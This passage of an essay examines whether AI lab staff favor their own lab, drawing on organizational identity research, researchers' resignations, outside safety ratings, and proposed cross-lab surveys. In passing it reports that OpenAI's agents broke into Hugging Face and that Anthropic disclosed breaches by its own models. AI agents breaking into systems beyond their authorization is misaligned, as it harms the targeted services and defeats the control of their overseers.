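Kreiner and Ashforth's results supported treating the four states as distinct. Each person gets a score for every state, so a researcher can score fairly high on two at once. They linked ambivalence to jobs with conflicting demands, to organizations that stand for incompatible things, and to feeling that the employer has broken an unwritten promise. A safety researcher could face all three. She looks for dangers in a product her employer wants to sell, the company warns about AI while building it, and it may have promised her computing power that she never received.

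Among the 72 engineering employees, ambivalence and disidentification were hard to tell apart (r = 0.83, or about 0.92 after correcting for measurement error). Few of them were unhappy with the company, and those few may have produced most of the correlation. After the company proposed changing its pension plan, disidentification rose from 1.18 to 1.55 on a five-point scale at the older of its two sites, while identification stayed at about 4.3. Only about 20 people there answered both surveys, but the result suggests that employees can start to turn against an employer while still feeling part of it.

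Mixed feelings also seem to affect what people do. *Mixed feelings, mixed blessing* reports an experiment with 199 employees and a survey of 564. In both, identification had a weaker effect on how much people helped their organization beyond their duties if they also felt ambivalent about it. *Extending the expanded model of organizational identification to occupations* surveyed 251 call-center workers in India and found that people can have the same four attitudes toward an occupation. A researcher could therefore be ambivalent about OpenAI but identify wholeheartedly with AI safety as a line of work.

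### Defining oneself against an organization

The best-known study of disidentification concerns the National Rifle Association (NRA), which opposes gun control in the United States. Elsbach and Bhattacharya (2001), in *Defining Who You Are By What You're Not*, held focus groups in Atlanta, then surveyed the area by mail. People who disidentified with the NRA saw themselves as separate from it and as its enemy or rival. One participant said of the NRA, "I can't even comprehend what they're thinking." According to INFORMS's *NEGATIVE PERCEPTION OF NRA, CONTROVERSIAL ORGANIZATIONS HELPS MANY MAINTAIN A POSITIVE IDENTITY* (2001), people rejected the NRA more if they had little personal experience of its members or assumed its members all thought alike.

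In *Us Versus Them*, Bhattacharya and Elsbach sorted 405 survey respondents into 55 who identified with the NRA, 50 who disidentified with it and 300 who did neither. Identification was related to personal experiences, and disidentification to values. Both groups talked about the NRA, but only those who identified with it took action.

A person can reject the NRA without feeling attached to any gun control group. Similarly, an Anthropic employee might define herself against OpenAI and feel little for Anthropic. Her contempt for OpenAI would look like loyalty to Anthropic, but it would probably survive a move to Google DeepMind. The NRA results also suggest that Anthropic employees who have never worked with OpenAI's people will reject OpenAI more readily than those who have. That comparison would have to exclude people who left OpenAI because they disliked it.

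The people who rejected the NRA were members of the public and gave up nothing by doing so. An employee who feels the same way about her own lab has to keep working there or quit. Engineers in demand can easily quit, so few people who fully disidentify with a lab are likely to stay.

### Dissent from people who care about the group

Loyal members usually conform to their group's norms, but some are among its loudest critics. *On Being Both With Us and Against Us* (Packer, 2008) explains this by distinguishing dissent (challenging a norm to change it) from disengagement (distancing oneself from the group).

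If a lab routinely cuts safety tests short, an engineer who doesn't care much about the lab may think this foolish and start answering recruiters' emails. One who identifies strongly with the lab and sees no harm in the practice will go along with it. But if she decides that it will ruin the lab, Packer expects her to be the one who argues with her manager. In later experiments, strongly identified members were willing to dissent after thinking about how a norm could harm their group, but not after thinking about how it could harm individuals. Surveys of employees are less consistent. Some found no link, or a negative one, between identification and breaking rules for the organization's good.

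According to Packer's model, a lab's critics may still identify strongly with it. But if identification can lead to both praise and criticism, someone could use it to explain any remark after the fact. To test the model fairly, researchers would have to ask employees whether they think a norm harms the lab, and only then record who speaks up.

Groups also tolerate some kinds of dissent better than others. *Social Identity and Dissent* reports experiments with left- and right-leaning Israelis. People who identified strongly with their side were more willing to break with its norms when this also meant opposing the other side. Participants punished dissent more when it agreed with the other side, and strong identifiers punished it most. If labs work like political camps, an Anthropic researcher can fairly safely say that Anthropic should be even stricter than OpenAI, but would find it harder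 to say that OpenAI deserves more trust.

### Zarkesh's letter to Anthropic

Zarkesh made roughly that point in November 2026, about three months after he quit Anthropic. He had joined in October 2024 to train models to use computers, and ended up leading a team that built research infrastructure. He left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

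Zarkesh starts from a belief he once shared, that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good. Anyone who believes this has an altruistic reason to keep Anthropic ahead, which makes it easier to compromise on safety when caution would mean falling behind. He thinks this helps explain how the company's strategy changed. At first it was unsure whether to do research on making models more capable. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it came to consider progress toward self-improving AI desirable.

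He then argues that "the more charitable Anthropic becomes in its view of its competitors," the harder its own acceleration is to justify on safety grounds. A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose Anthropic has a 25 percent chance of being first to build superhuman AI and would then have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose also that its presence speeds up the race, which adds 2 percentage points to the overall risk. If an employee puts the rivals' risk at 32 percent, the chance that Anthropic wins instead of them lowers the overall risk by 3 points, or 1 point after subtracting the effect of the faster race. If she changes only her opinion of the rivals and decides that 26 percent is fairer, the reduction falls to 1.5 points, and by her estimate Anthropic is making the world slightly more dangerous.

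Zarkesh says the same pressure affects individuals. He found it "deeply unsettling" to consider that work he was proud of might have done harm, and that possibility became harder to dismiss the more he saw competitors share Anthropic's worries. He had doubts before he resigned, but says he didn't realize how much his own reasoning was motivated until he had left.

In his account, the threat is to a person's self-image as an altruist, which isn't quite organizational identification. Someone who felt no bond with Anthropic could still need to believe that her work there was good. Comparing people who are equally attached to the company but do different jobs could separate the two explanations. If the need to justify one's work explains the favoritism, those who make models more capable should distrust OpenAI more than those who study how to control them.

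His change of mind could also have less to do with bias than he thinks. After leaving, he had hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, people in AI safety and journalists, so he may have learned things about OpenAI that he couldn't learn at Anthropic. OpenAI had also just changed its behavior by publishing its pretraining losses, which he calls "a true olive branch." He had exchanged one social circle for another, whose members have their own opinions of Anthropic. And people who resign may want to justify their decision.

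Still, Zarkesh credits Anthropic in his letter with valuable research and real sacrifices, and he remains confident that Dario Amodei cares immensely about the world. His opinion of the other labs changed most. If he learned mainly about Anthropic while working there, his earlier distrust of its rivals must have come from something else, perhaps public evidence or what his colleagues said. We can't tell from his letter how many of those colleagues share that distrust, or whether OpenAI deserves it.

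### Coxon's resignation and his colleagues' reply

Jacob Coxon's comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic is unusual because he had worked at both. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Nolan, he said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes," while Anthropic's understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first." He therefore thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks better, but not that the company behaved any better. Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

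Insiders are not always defensive. Coxon's colleagues Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks backed up much of what he had said about the danger, rather than questioning his motives or competence. Hubinger wrote, "Jacob is correct here," and Marks added that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior." The disparaging reply came from an outsider, the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon could be so sure "after six weeks on the job," in a post reproduced in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026). Coxon had said that he spent three years at the two companies, so Bremmer may have meant only his time at Anthropic, or he may have been mistaken.

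Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence is more credible than praise would have been, because it could have hurt the company, which was about to sell shares to the public. But by Nolan's account, neither man endorsed Coxon's main charge, that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly. They agreed with him that the technology is dangerous, as Anthropic's own leaders also say. An employee who repeats the chief executive's warnings is conforming. He would be dissenting, in Packer's sense, if he said that Anthropic should stop or was no better than OpenAI.

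Their reply suggests that insiders accept some criticism, but like other warnings about AI from lab staff, it shows little about whether they favor their own lab.

### Resigning over one decision

Some researchers leave because of a particular decision. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, publicly resigned in July 2026 over the company's AI contract with the Pentagon, according to Mission Local. We can't infer his opinion of DeepMind's safety work from this, because a person can admire a lab's research and still refuse to help the military. Leaving also didn't make him kinder to DeepMind's competitors. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he told Mission Local that "OpenAI's negligence today might endanger everyone tomorrow." Since the break-in really happened, his criticism may have been a fair judgment rather than derogation of a rival.

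The OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned in February 2026, after the company moved to put ads in ChatGPT. *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'* (Global News) reports her "slow realization" that OpenAI no longer seemed interested in the questions she had come to work on. This sounds like the broken promise that Kreiner and Ashforth associated with ambivalence. Others had left OpenAI over similar complaints in 2024. Jan Leike co-led a safety team that OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power. He resigned that May, complaining that the company put products ahead of safety, and soon joined Anthropic. Since he criticized OpenAI before he worked for its rival, attachment to Anthropic is a poor explanation for his criticism. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind warned of the dangers of advanced AI in a letter (Burga, 2024,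 *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*).

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, left in the same week as Hitzig, but more gently. He was proud of his work but wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions." He added in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he had wanted to say goodbye "honestly, lovingly." His affection for his colleagues and his unease about the company fit ambivalent identification well. But Landymore, who covered the departure for Futurism, called Sharma's resignation letter "painfully devoid of specifics," and outsiders can't check a complaint about values without knowing which decision prompted it.

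### Reasons for staying

In the Palisade Research interviews, lab employees also explained why they stay. Palisade recorded 22 interviews and at first published 12 on its website, frominside.ai. The series isn't neutral, since Palisade says it broadly agrees with Coxon. Only one of the 12 people had worked at Anthropic.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 percent or more, which he calls "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. SMARTmania reports that he would leave if he didn't believe that his own work directly reduces the risk. He could stay for this reason even if he considered DeepMind no better than OpenAI. Believing that one's own research helps is also flattering, but it is a narrower belief than faith in a lab, and other researchers can examine the work.

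Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic employee, said he left because AI needs real government oversight. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that companies exaggerate their need to coordinate and that each could stop on its own. If he's right, every lab loses an important excuse for building AI, however careful its staff are.

According to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*, when the interviewers raised the suspicion that the alarm about AI is marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to distrust her because the lab pays her. Her candor doesn't correct for any bias, since a person can know that her salary might influence her without knowing how much.

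Some employees stay and spend their own money opposing their bosses. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave millions to Leading the Future, a political group whose network spent $6 million against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who supported AI safety laws. Mission Local found that 16 OpenAI employees gave Bores a total of $86,000, and that two gave $205,000 to a committee that backed him. They kept their jobs while funding a candidate their president wanted to defeat, which is evidence against blind loyalty. Anthropic employees also gave to Bores, but so did groups that Amodei funded, so their donations can't show whether they would have opposed Amodei. The 16 donors are also a tiny part of OpenAI's staff, and people can support regulation without thinking poorly of their own lab.

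### What people remember and what they leave out

People who resign tell their story knowing how it ended. A researcher who leaves in disgust may remember years of growing doubt when she had been fairly content until the last few months. Hitzig's slow realization and Zarkesh's gradual unease may have happened just as they describe, but neither account includes a record written at the time.

Employees who stay may be tactful because they want a promotion, own shares, or don't want to embarrass their friends. In a post collected in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" and express more fear in private. People who leave can also have reasons for tact. Anyone who signed the kind of non-disparagement agreement that Daniel Kokotajlo refused would have had to keep criticism of OpenAI private.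 Joe Carlsmith praised Open Philanthropy warmly as he left it for Anthropic. He may have been entirely sincere, but a person changing jobs in a small field has little to gain by being rude.

An outside institution could measure how much researchers who leave misremember their earlier opinions, and how much those who stay soften theirs in public. Every six months, it would ask employees to rate from 0 to 10 how far they trust each lab to act responsibly, and it would keep the answers sealed. Suppose a researcher gives OpenAI a 4 just before resigning from Anthropic. Half a year later she gives it a 6 and recalls having given it a 2. Her rating rose by 2 points, but she would describe a rise of 4, so half of the change she described would come from misremembering. For employees who stay, the institution could compare the sealed ratings with what they say in public. If someone gives Anthropic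 a 5 in private but talks about it as if it were an 8, tact accounts for the 3-point difference.

It would also have to contact the people who haven't spoken publicly. Most employees who resign don't write an open letter, and most who stay don't give interviews to a group that wants AI development to slow down. Those who do speak probably hold stronger opinions than the rest, or have less to lose. There is especially little testimony from Anthropic because, as Zarkesh points out, few people leave.

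## Comparing insiders' and outsiders' ratings of AI labs

Researchers who speak publicly about their labs choose which labs to discuss and what to judge them on, so their opinions are hard to compare. Several outside organizations have rated all the leading labs on the same questions. If the labs' staff answered those questions too, we could see whether they rate their own lab higher, relative to the others, than outsiders do.

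### Expert ratings

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts on AI research and governance gave nine companies grades from A+ to F. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains until June 3. The experts graded the domains they knew best and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

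*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored only safety frameworks, the policies in which companies describe how they will identify and control catastrophic risks. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, compared 12 of these documents with 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Lab | Overall grade, 2026 index | Existential safety, 2026 index | Written framework, 2025 |
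|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | D+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | D+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | D | 20% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | F | 21% |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | 16% |

An Anthropic researcher who considers her lab the safest therefore agrees with both sets of raters. But a lab can rank first without being safe. The existential safety grades cover companies' plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and no company got more than a D+. This domain is the most relevant to the question of who should build superhuman AI. Anthropic led OpenAI in it, but not by enough to earn a better letter grade, and one expert called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate." Another expert complained of companies "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when they hardly differ on the largest risks.

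OpenAI's staff can point to favorable results too. The index's experts ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it tested for a broader range of dangers. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI the highest scores for identifying and analyzing risks, while Anthropic led on treating risks and on governance. They weighted these four dimensions equally, but if governance counted half as much as each of the others, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 33 percent to 32 percent.

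The raters have their own leanings. The institute gives companies credit for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A lab that thinks careful companies should develop superintelligence first is unlikely to endorse the call, though the endorsement is only one of 37 indicators. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

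Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of another company, G42, which came third with 24 percent, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. They also reviewed one another's scores until few disagreements remained, so they didn't reach their consensus independently. The two ratings aren't fully independent of each other either, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators for its own grades on safety frameworks.

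Stelling and colleagues judged what companies had promised, and they acknowledge that a company may not keep its promises. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which companies usually publish them. Meta narrowly outscored Google DeepMind because Meta commits more firmly in its framework to modeling risks and to monitoring models after release. Raters who considered research and other evidence as well as promises put Google DeepMind ahead.

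Both ratings predate important events. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, before the company withdrew its pledge to pause. The institute stopped collecting evidence a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and before Anthropic disclosed breaches by its own models.

Still, the grades give a rough baseline for judging staff opinions. The experts put Anthropic 0.38 grade points above OpenAI. If Anthropic's staff used the same scale and gave their own lab a B+ and OpenAI a C−, their gap would be 1.6 points, about four times as large. They would agree with the experts on the order but would need a good reason for the larger gap.

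### Public opinion

In May 2026 the polling firm co/efficient asked 1,566 registered American voters which of eight large technology companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly. Fifty-nine percent chose none of them or were unsure. Google came first with 10 percent, according to Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026). Google may owe its lead partly to its search engine, since 60 percent of the voters rarely or never used AI tools. More voters viewed OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI negatively than positively, by margins of 20 to 42 points. Veleonis advises clients on public opinion, so it benefits if companies think the public views them poorly.

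Anthropic (2026) published a much larger poll, in which YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans in late 2025. Only 15 percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution in the poll. The federal government got 20 percent and independent experts 43 percent. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this, but the question covered AI companies in general, so it didn't measure whether people trust Anthropic more than its rivals.

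About 6 percent of Americans used AI every day both at work and at home. They trusted AI companies more than other Americans did, but they also trusted every other institution in the poll more. Using AI may have reassured them, or trusting people may be quicker to adopt it.

Few voters have compared the labs' safety practices, so these polls provide little evidence about which lab is the most careful. They are better evidence of how voters regard the labs. A lab employee who assumes that most Americans share her trust in her company is probably wrong.

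### A staff survey without comparisons

A search on December 4, 2026, found no published results from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) survey of AI lab staff. Once published, the results won't show how staff rate their own lab against others, because the survey doesn't compare companies.

AIWI tells participants that their answers can neither help nor hurt their employer. This is a sensible way to get honest answers, because an OpenAI employee who expected a public ranking might give Anthropic a 1 out of 10 without meaning it. But participants don't have to name their employer, and a study of favoritism can't use answers from people who don't.

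A survey that compared labs would have to deal with both problems. It could require participants to name their lab, and promise to publish only the average favoritism across all the labs. It could also catch impostors as AIWI does, by including trivial questions that only people inside the labs could easily answer.

### Every lab rates every lab

To measure favoritism, researchers would ask the staff of every lab to rate every lab, including their own, on one clearly defined question. They might ask, for example, how likely each lab is to delay a profitable model that fails a safety test, from 0 (certain not to) to 10 (certain to). Each group's average rating would then have up to four parts:

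Rating = overall mean + rater lab's leniency + rated lab's reputation + extra term for one's own lab

Leniency is how generously a lab's staff rate labs in general, and reputation is how highly raters in general rate a lab. The extra term applies only when people rate their own lab, and measures how much higher they rate it than their leniency and its reputation would predict.

Suppose three labs give these average ratings:

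| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Own lab minus average rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's staff | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| B's staff | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1.5 |
| C's staff | 7 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Extra term | 1 | 2 | 2 | |

A's staff give their own lab an 8, and the staff of B and C both give it a 7, so the extra term for A's staff is 1. B's staff give their lab a 7 and its rivals' staff give it a 5, while C's staff give their lab a 6 and its rivals' staff give it a 4, so the extra term is 2 for each. A's staff therefore exceed outsiders' ratings of their lab by the least, although they have the largest gap between their own lab and its rivals. Judged by that gap alone, shown in the last column, A's staff would look very biased and C's staff perfectly fair.

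In this example, every lab's staff are equally lenient. Without the extra terms, the labs would average 7, 5 and 4, for an overall mean of 5.33. A's reputation is 1.67 points above that mean, so its staff rate their own lab at 5.33 + 0 + 1.67 + 1 = 8.

Now suppose C's staff gave every lab one more point, for ratings of 8, 6 and 7. Their rating of their own lab would be 3 points above what the other labs' staff gave it. But they would also have rated A and B a point higher than other raters did, so the model would attribute that point to leniency and keep C's extra term at 2.

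The calculation needs at least three labs. With two, researchers can work out the sum of the two extra terms but not the size of each. This is why researchers couldn't tell which group was biased in the earlier example, where Anthropic's and OpenAI's staff rated each other's decisions.

With three labs, researchers can also check for grudges. If the model is right, A's rating of B, B's rating of C and C's rating of A should add up to the same total as the three ratings in the other direction. Here both totals are 16. If B's staff had a grudge against A and gave it a 5 instead of a 7, the second total would fall to 14. To account for this, researchers would have to add a term for rivalry between two particular labs, which would require data from more labs.

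An extra term can't distinguish favoritism from derogation. B's staff might add 2 points to their own lab's rating, or take 2 points off each rival's. In the second case, the model would treat them as harsh raters who make an exception for their own lab. Having them also rate an unnamed lab, as in the name-swap test, would help separate the two. Academics who work for none of the labs could also take part, so that a lab's reputation wouldn't depend only on its competitors' ratings.

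The survey would need a fair number of people. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points and 50 people answered at each lab, each extra term would have a margin of error of about 0.9 points. The difference between A's extra term and B's would have a margin of about 1.4 points, which is too large to show that A's staff were less biased. With 200 people at each lab, that margin would fall to about 0.7 points, which is small enough to show it.

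Some employees may prefer a rival, so an extra term can also be negative. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) describes OpenAI employees whose political donations aligned with Anthropic, a direct competitor. They sided with Anthropic on regulation but might still consider OpenAI the more careful lab. The survey would let them say which lab they trust more.

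### How many staff must be wrong

Suppose three AI labs each employ 100 people, and 80 at each consider their own lab the safest. At most one lab can be the safest, so the 80 are wrong at two or more of the labs. That is at least 160 of the 300 employees, or 53 percent.

The real share could be higher. If everyone has to name a lab, the 20 people at A who named B or C are also wrong, which brings the total to 60 percent. If the safest lab is one that nobody asked about, all 240 people who chose their own lab, or 80 percent, are wrong. The minimum also rises with the number of labs. With five labs of equal size, it would be four-fifths of 80 percent, or 64 percent.

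This holds only if everyone judges the labs by the same criterion. If A's staff mean that their lab has the best governance and B's staff mean that theirs runs the broadest safety tests, both groups may be right. The index's experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI the lead in different domains, so staff at the two labs could easily seem to disagree when they are using different criteria.

The evidence about the labs is thin, so people can be wrong without being biased, but honest mistakes should not consistently favor people's own labs. If nobody favored their own lab and everybody had the same information, about the same share of staff at labs A, B and C would choose A. If 80 percent of the staff at each lab choose their own, something connected with working there must influence their answers.

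### Inside knowledge and the extra term

That influence could be what people learn at work. A's staff may rate their lab a point higher than its rivals do because they know good things about it that outsiders don't. The Future of Life Institute can't assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because companies rarely disclose this. It also admits that its focus on practices it can document may undervalue safety culture. A security engineer at one of these labs would know a lot about both its spending on weight security and its safety culture.

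Staff learn bad news about their lab as well as good. If outsiders guess sensibly about what they can't see, some labs will be better than their reputation and others worse. If inside knowledge were the only reason the ratings differed, staff would rate some labs higher than outsiders do and others lower, and the differences would average about zero. If staff at every lab rated their own lab higher than outsiders did, there would have to be another explanation. Staff might favor their own labs, people who already thought highly of a lab might have joined it, or outsiders might be too pessimistic about all the labs. The last is possible, but companies have more reason to publicize their virtues than to hide them.

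Insiders may also find it hard to interpret what they see. According to Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, about half the respondents to an earlier AIWI survey weren't confident they could tell whether a particular observation was a serious cause for concern. Most lab insiders didn't know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy. If an engineer can't tell whether a strange test result is serious, she may interpret it according to her general opinion of the lab.

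### Forecasts, former staff and embedded evaluators

Forecasts would show whether a high opinion of one's lab rests on knowledge. Suppose lab A has promised to take 20 safety measures by the end of the year. On average, its own staff give each measure a 90 percent chance of happening on time, while staff at other labs give it 75 percent. If A takes 18 of them on time, its staff knew something others didn't. If it takes 15, the outsiders were right and A's staff were too optimistic, as Google's employees were in the company's prediction markets.

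The forecasts should also cover other labs' promises, to distinguish favoritism toward one's own lab from a general expectation that companies finish on time. They would work best for specific commitments, such as xAI's promise to share its evaluation results. Forecasts about which lab would handle superhuman AI best can't be scored until it is too late to use the results. Staff can also influence the outcome at their own lab, and might work harder to meet a deadline because they had predicted that the lab would meet it.

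People who have left a lab know a lot about it and have less reason to favor it. If staff who moved from A to B still gave A an 8, inside knowledge would be a good explanation for the high ratings from A's current staff. If they gave A a 7 like their new colleagues, identification would be more likely. But people often leave because they are unhappy, so researchers should pay particular attention to those who left for unrelated reasons, such as a spouse's new job. They should also ask who still owns shares in their old lab.

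David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, so he knew far more than those reports contained. When he resigned in 2026, he wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and needed to change their culture, according to Zvi. His criticism of OpenAI was informed, but he was also criticizing the rest of the industry. A survey could ask him whether he ranks OpenAI above or below Anthropic.

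Embedded evaluators might learn what staff know without sharing the staff's loyalties. Six METR researchers now have laptops, office space and access to internal tools at Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues who work on AI alignment. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It adds that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they assess.

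Suppose lab A's staff rated it an 8, and METR's researchers, like other outsiders, rated it a 7 before they got access. If the researchers gave it an 8 after six months inside, the one-point difference would look like a result of the staff's knowledge of the lab. If they still gave it a 7, the difference would look more like favoritism or selection.

However, evaluators who eat lunch with a lab's staff every day may come to identify with the lab, as Bauer suspected auditors do with their clients. To check for this, a second team could study the same documents and interview transcripts from its own offices. If the team at the lab rated the lab 8 and the other team rated it 7, the difference couldn't come from the documents or transcripts. The first team might have learned something from casual conversations, but it might also have grown fond of the people it was evaluating.

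The evaluators would also need similar access to several labs. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged. If METR rated Anthropic above OpenAI, that might be partly because it had seen more of Anthropic's good work, though it would also have had more chances to find Anthropic's faults.

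Embedded evaluators differ in how independent they are. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Several evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. A high rating from Accenture could reflect what it learned at Anthropic or its interest in pleasing a business partner.

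The right to publish also matters. METR doesn't need Anthropic's approval to publish, and if the company has sensitive information removed, METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. The nonprofit SecureBio, which does narrower reviews, needs Anthropic's permission to publish its results. A favorable review from SecureBio is therefore weaker evidence than one from METR, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavorable one.

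## Whether shared identity and joint work reduce the bias

Outside evaluators can correct for a lab's bias, but they don't make its staff fairer to rivals. Psychologists have tried to make hostile groups in other settings fairer to each other by giving them a task they can only finish together or by leading them to see themselves as one larger group.

### The Robbers Cave camp

The best-known attempt to reduce bias between groups took place in 1954 at a summer camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues chose 22 boys, about 11 years old, who didn't know one another. The researchers split them into two groups, which named themselves the Eagles and the Rattlers, and set the groups against each other in a tournament. *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1954) describes how the researchers then tried to end the resulting hostility.

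The researchers first tested whether contact alone would reduce hostility between the groups of boys. Over two days they brought the groups together seven times, for 15 minutes to about an hour each time, to eat, watch films or set off firecrackers. The boys kept to their own groups and insulted the others, and at the seventh meeting, a lunch, they threw mashed potatoes at each other.

Next the researchers introduced superordinate goals, which both groups badly wanted to reach but could only reach together. They secretly shut off the camp's water, put boulders over the valve and stuffed the tank's faucet with sacking, so that thirsty boys from both groups had to find the fault. Later the boys worked together to start a truck and pooled their money to see the film *Treasure Island*, according to JoVE, a publisher of science videos. Pollack Peacebuilding's *The Foundations of Intergroup Conflict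 Research* reports that a food fight followed the first joint task, but the hostility eased with each later one.

After the tournament, about 6 percent of the boys the Rattlers named as friends were Eagles, and by the end of the camp 36 percent were. Among the boys the Eagles named, the share who were Rattlers rose from about 8 to 23 percent. Boys in both groups still named mostly friends from their own group.

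The joint goals may not explain all of the drop in hostility. The same boys went through the contact first and the joint goals second, and no comparison group spent those days without joint goals. Some of the hostility might have faded anyway once the tournament was over.

Perry (2014), in *The view from the boys*, looked at how the participants saw Sherif's studies. In a later book, according to Australian Book Review, she argued that the staff had engineered the conflict and that some boys knew the adults were manipulating them. She also uncovered a nearly identical 1953 study that Sherif had abandoned and kept quiet about. All the boys at that camp had met and could make friends before the researchers divided them, and The Psychologist reports that the two groups then showed sportsmanship and helped each other instead of turning hostile. As Dublin Review of Books' *Them and Us* (2018)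 points out, manipulation by the researchers doesn't make their theory wrong, but it does make the study weaker evidence for it.

Sherif's abandoned camp may resemble the AI labs more than his famous one. Many researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had studied or worked together before they became competitors. If earlier friendships protect against hostility, those researchers should be fairer to rival labs than colleagues who know nobody there. But some of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after bitter arguments, and Sherif's campers had no such history.

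### Seeing two groups as one

Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio proposed an explanation for why joint goals work, called the common in-group identity model. It has three steps:

1. Something about the situation, such as a joint task, equal status or a shared name, makes the line between two groups less noticeable.
2. Members stop thinking of "us" and "them" and start thinking of everybody as "us."
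3. They extend to the former outsiders the favoritism they already showed their own group.

People in this model are as partial as before, but to a larger group. Anyone who remains outside that group gains nothing.

Gaertner, Dovidio and two colleagues tested whether a shared identity reduces bias in a 1989 experiment. Students in groups of three worked on a problem about surviving a plane crash in winter, and then each group met another. The experimenters varied the seating, the names and the way the students worked so that the six people would feel like one group, two groups or separate individuals. Students who felt like one group or like individuals were less biased than those who felt like two groups. Those in the one-group condition liked the former outsiders more, while those who felt like individuals mainly liked their former partners less. If an Anthropic researcher came to rate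 OpenAI and Anthropic equally, it would therefore be worth checking whether their rating of OpenAI had risen or their rating of Anthropic had fallen.

The psychologist Betty Bachman, with Gaertner and Dovidio, surveyed executives whose banks had merged. Those who saw the merged bank as a single group showed less favoritism toward people from their old bank. However, the survey couldn't show which came first. Keeping his job and getting along with his new colleagues might have led an executive both to feel part of one group and to judge those colleagues fairly.

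The merged bank also paid everyone's salary, and its executives no longer gained by beating one another. OpenAI and Anthropic still compete for customers, so their staff would have to share a looser identity, such as "AI safety researchers."

### Whose version of the larger group

Amélie Mummendey and Michael Wenzel published the main objection to the model in 1999. They argued that people judge another group by the standards of a larger group that includes both, but base those standards on their own group, a tendency they called in-group projection. The other group then seems to fall short, so a shared identity can make people harsher toward it.

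Suppose safety researchers at one lab spend 70 percent of their time studying how models work internally and 30 percent monitoring what the models do. At a second lab of the same size, the split is reversed. The true average is 50–50, so both labs are 20 points from it. If the first lab's staff believe a typical safety researcher spends 60 percent of her time on internals, they will see themselves as 10 points from the norm and the second lab as 30. Staff at the second lab could make the same mistake in the other direction. Both groups would sincerely identify as AI safety researchers and still think the other lab wasn't doing much real safety work.

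In 2004 Sven Waldzus, Mummendey and two colleagues found that riders of sport motorcycles and riders of choppers each considered their own group more typical of bikers than the other group thought it was. Primary and secondary school teachers disagreed in the same way about how typical they were of teachers. Other experiments by the same team suggest that people project their own group's traits onto a larger group less when they think of the larger group as diverse. A cross-lab meeting might therefore do better to start with the different ways of working on safety than with a definition of a good safety researcher.

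In-group projection might also explain why Anthropic and OpenAI each wanted to base common safety standards on measures it already used. But experience could explain it too, since a lab knows most about the measures it has tried.

### Keeping the groups distinct

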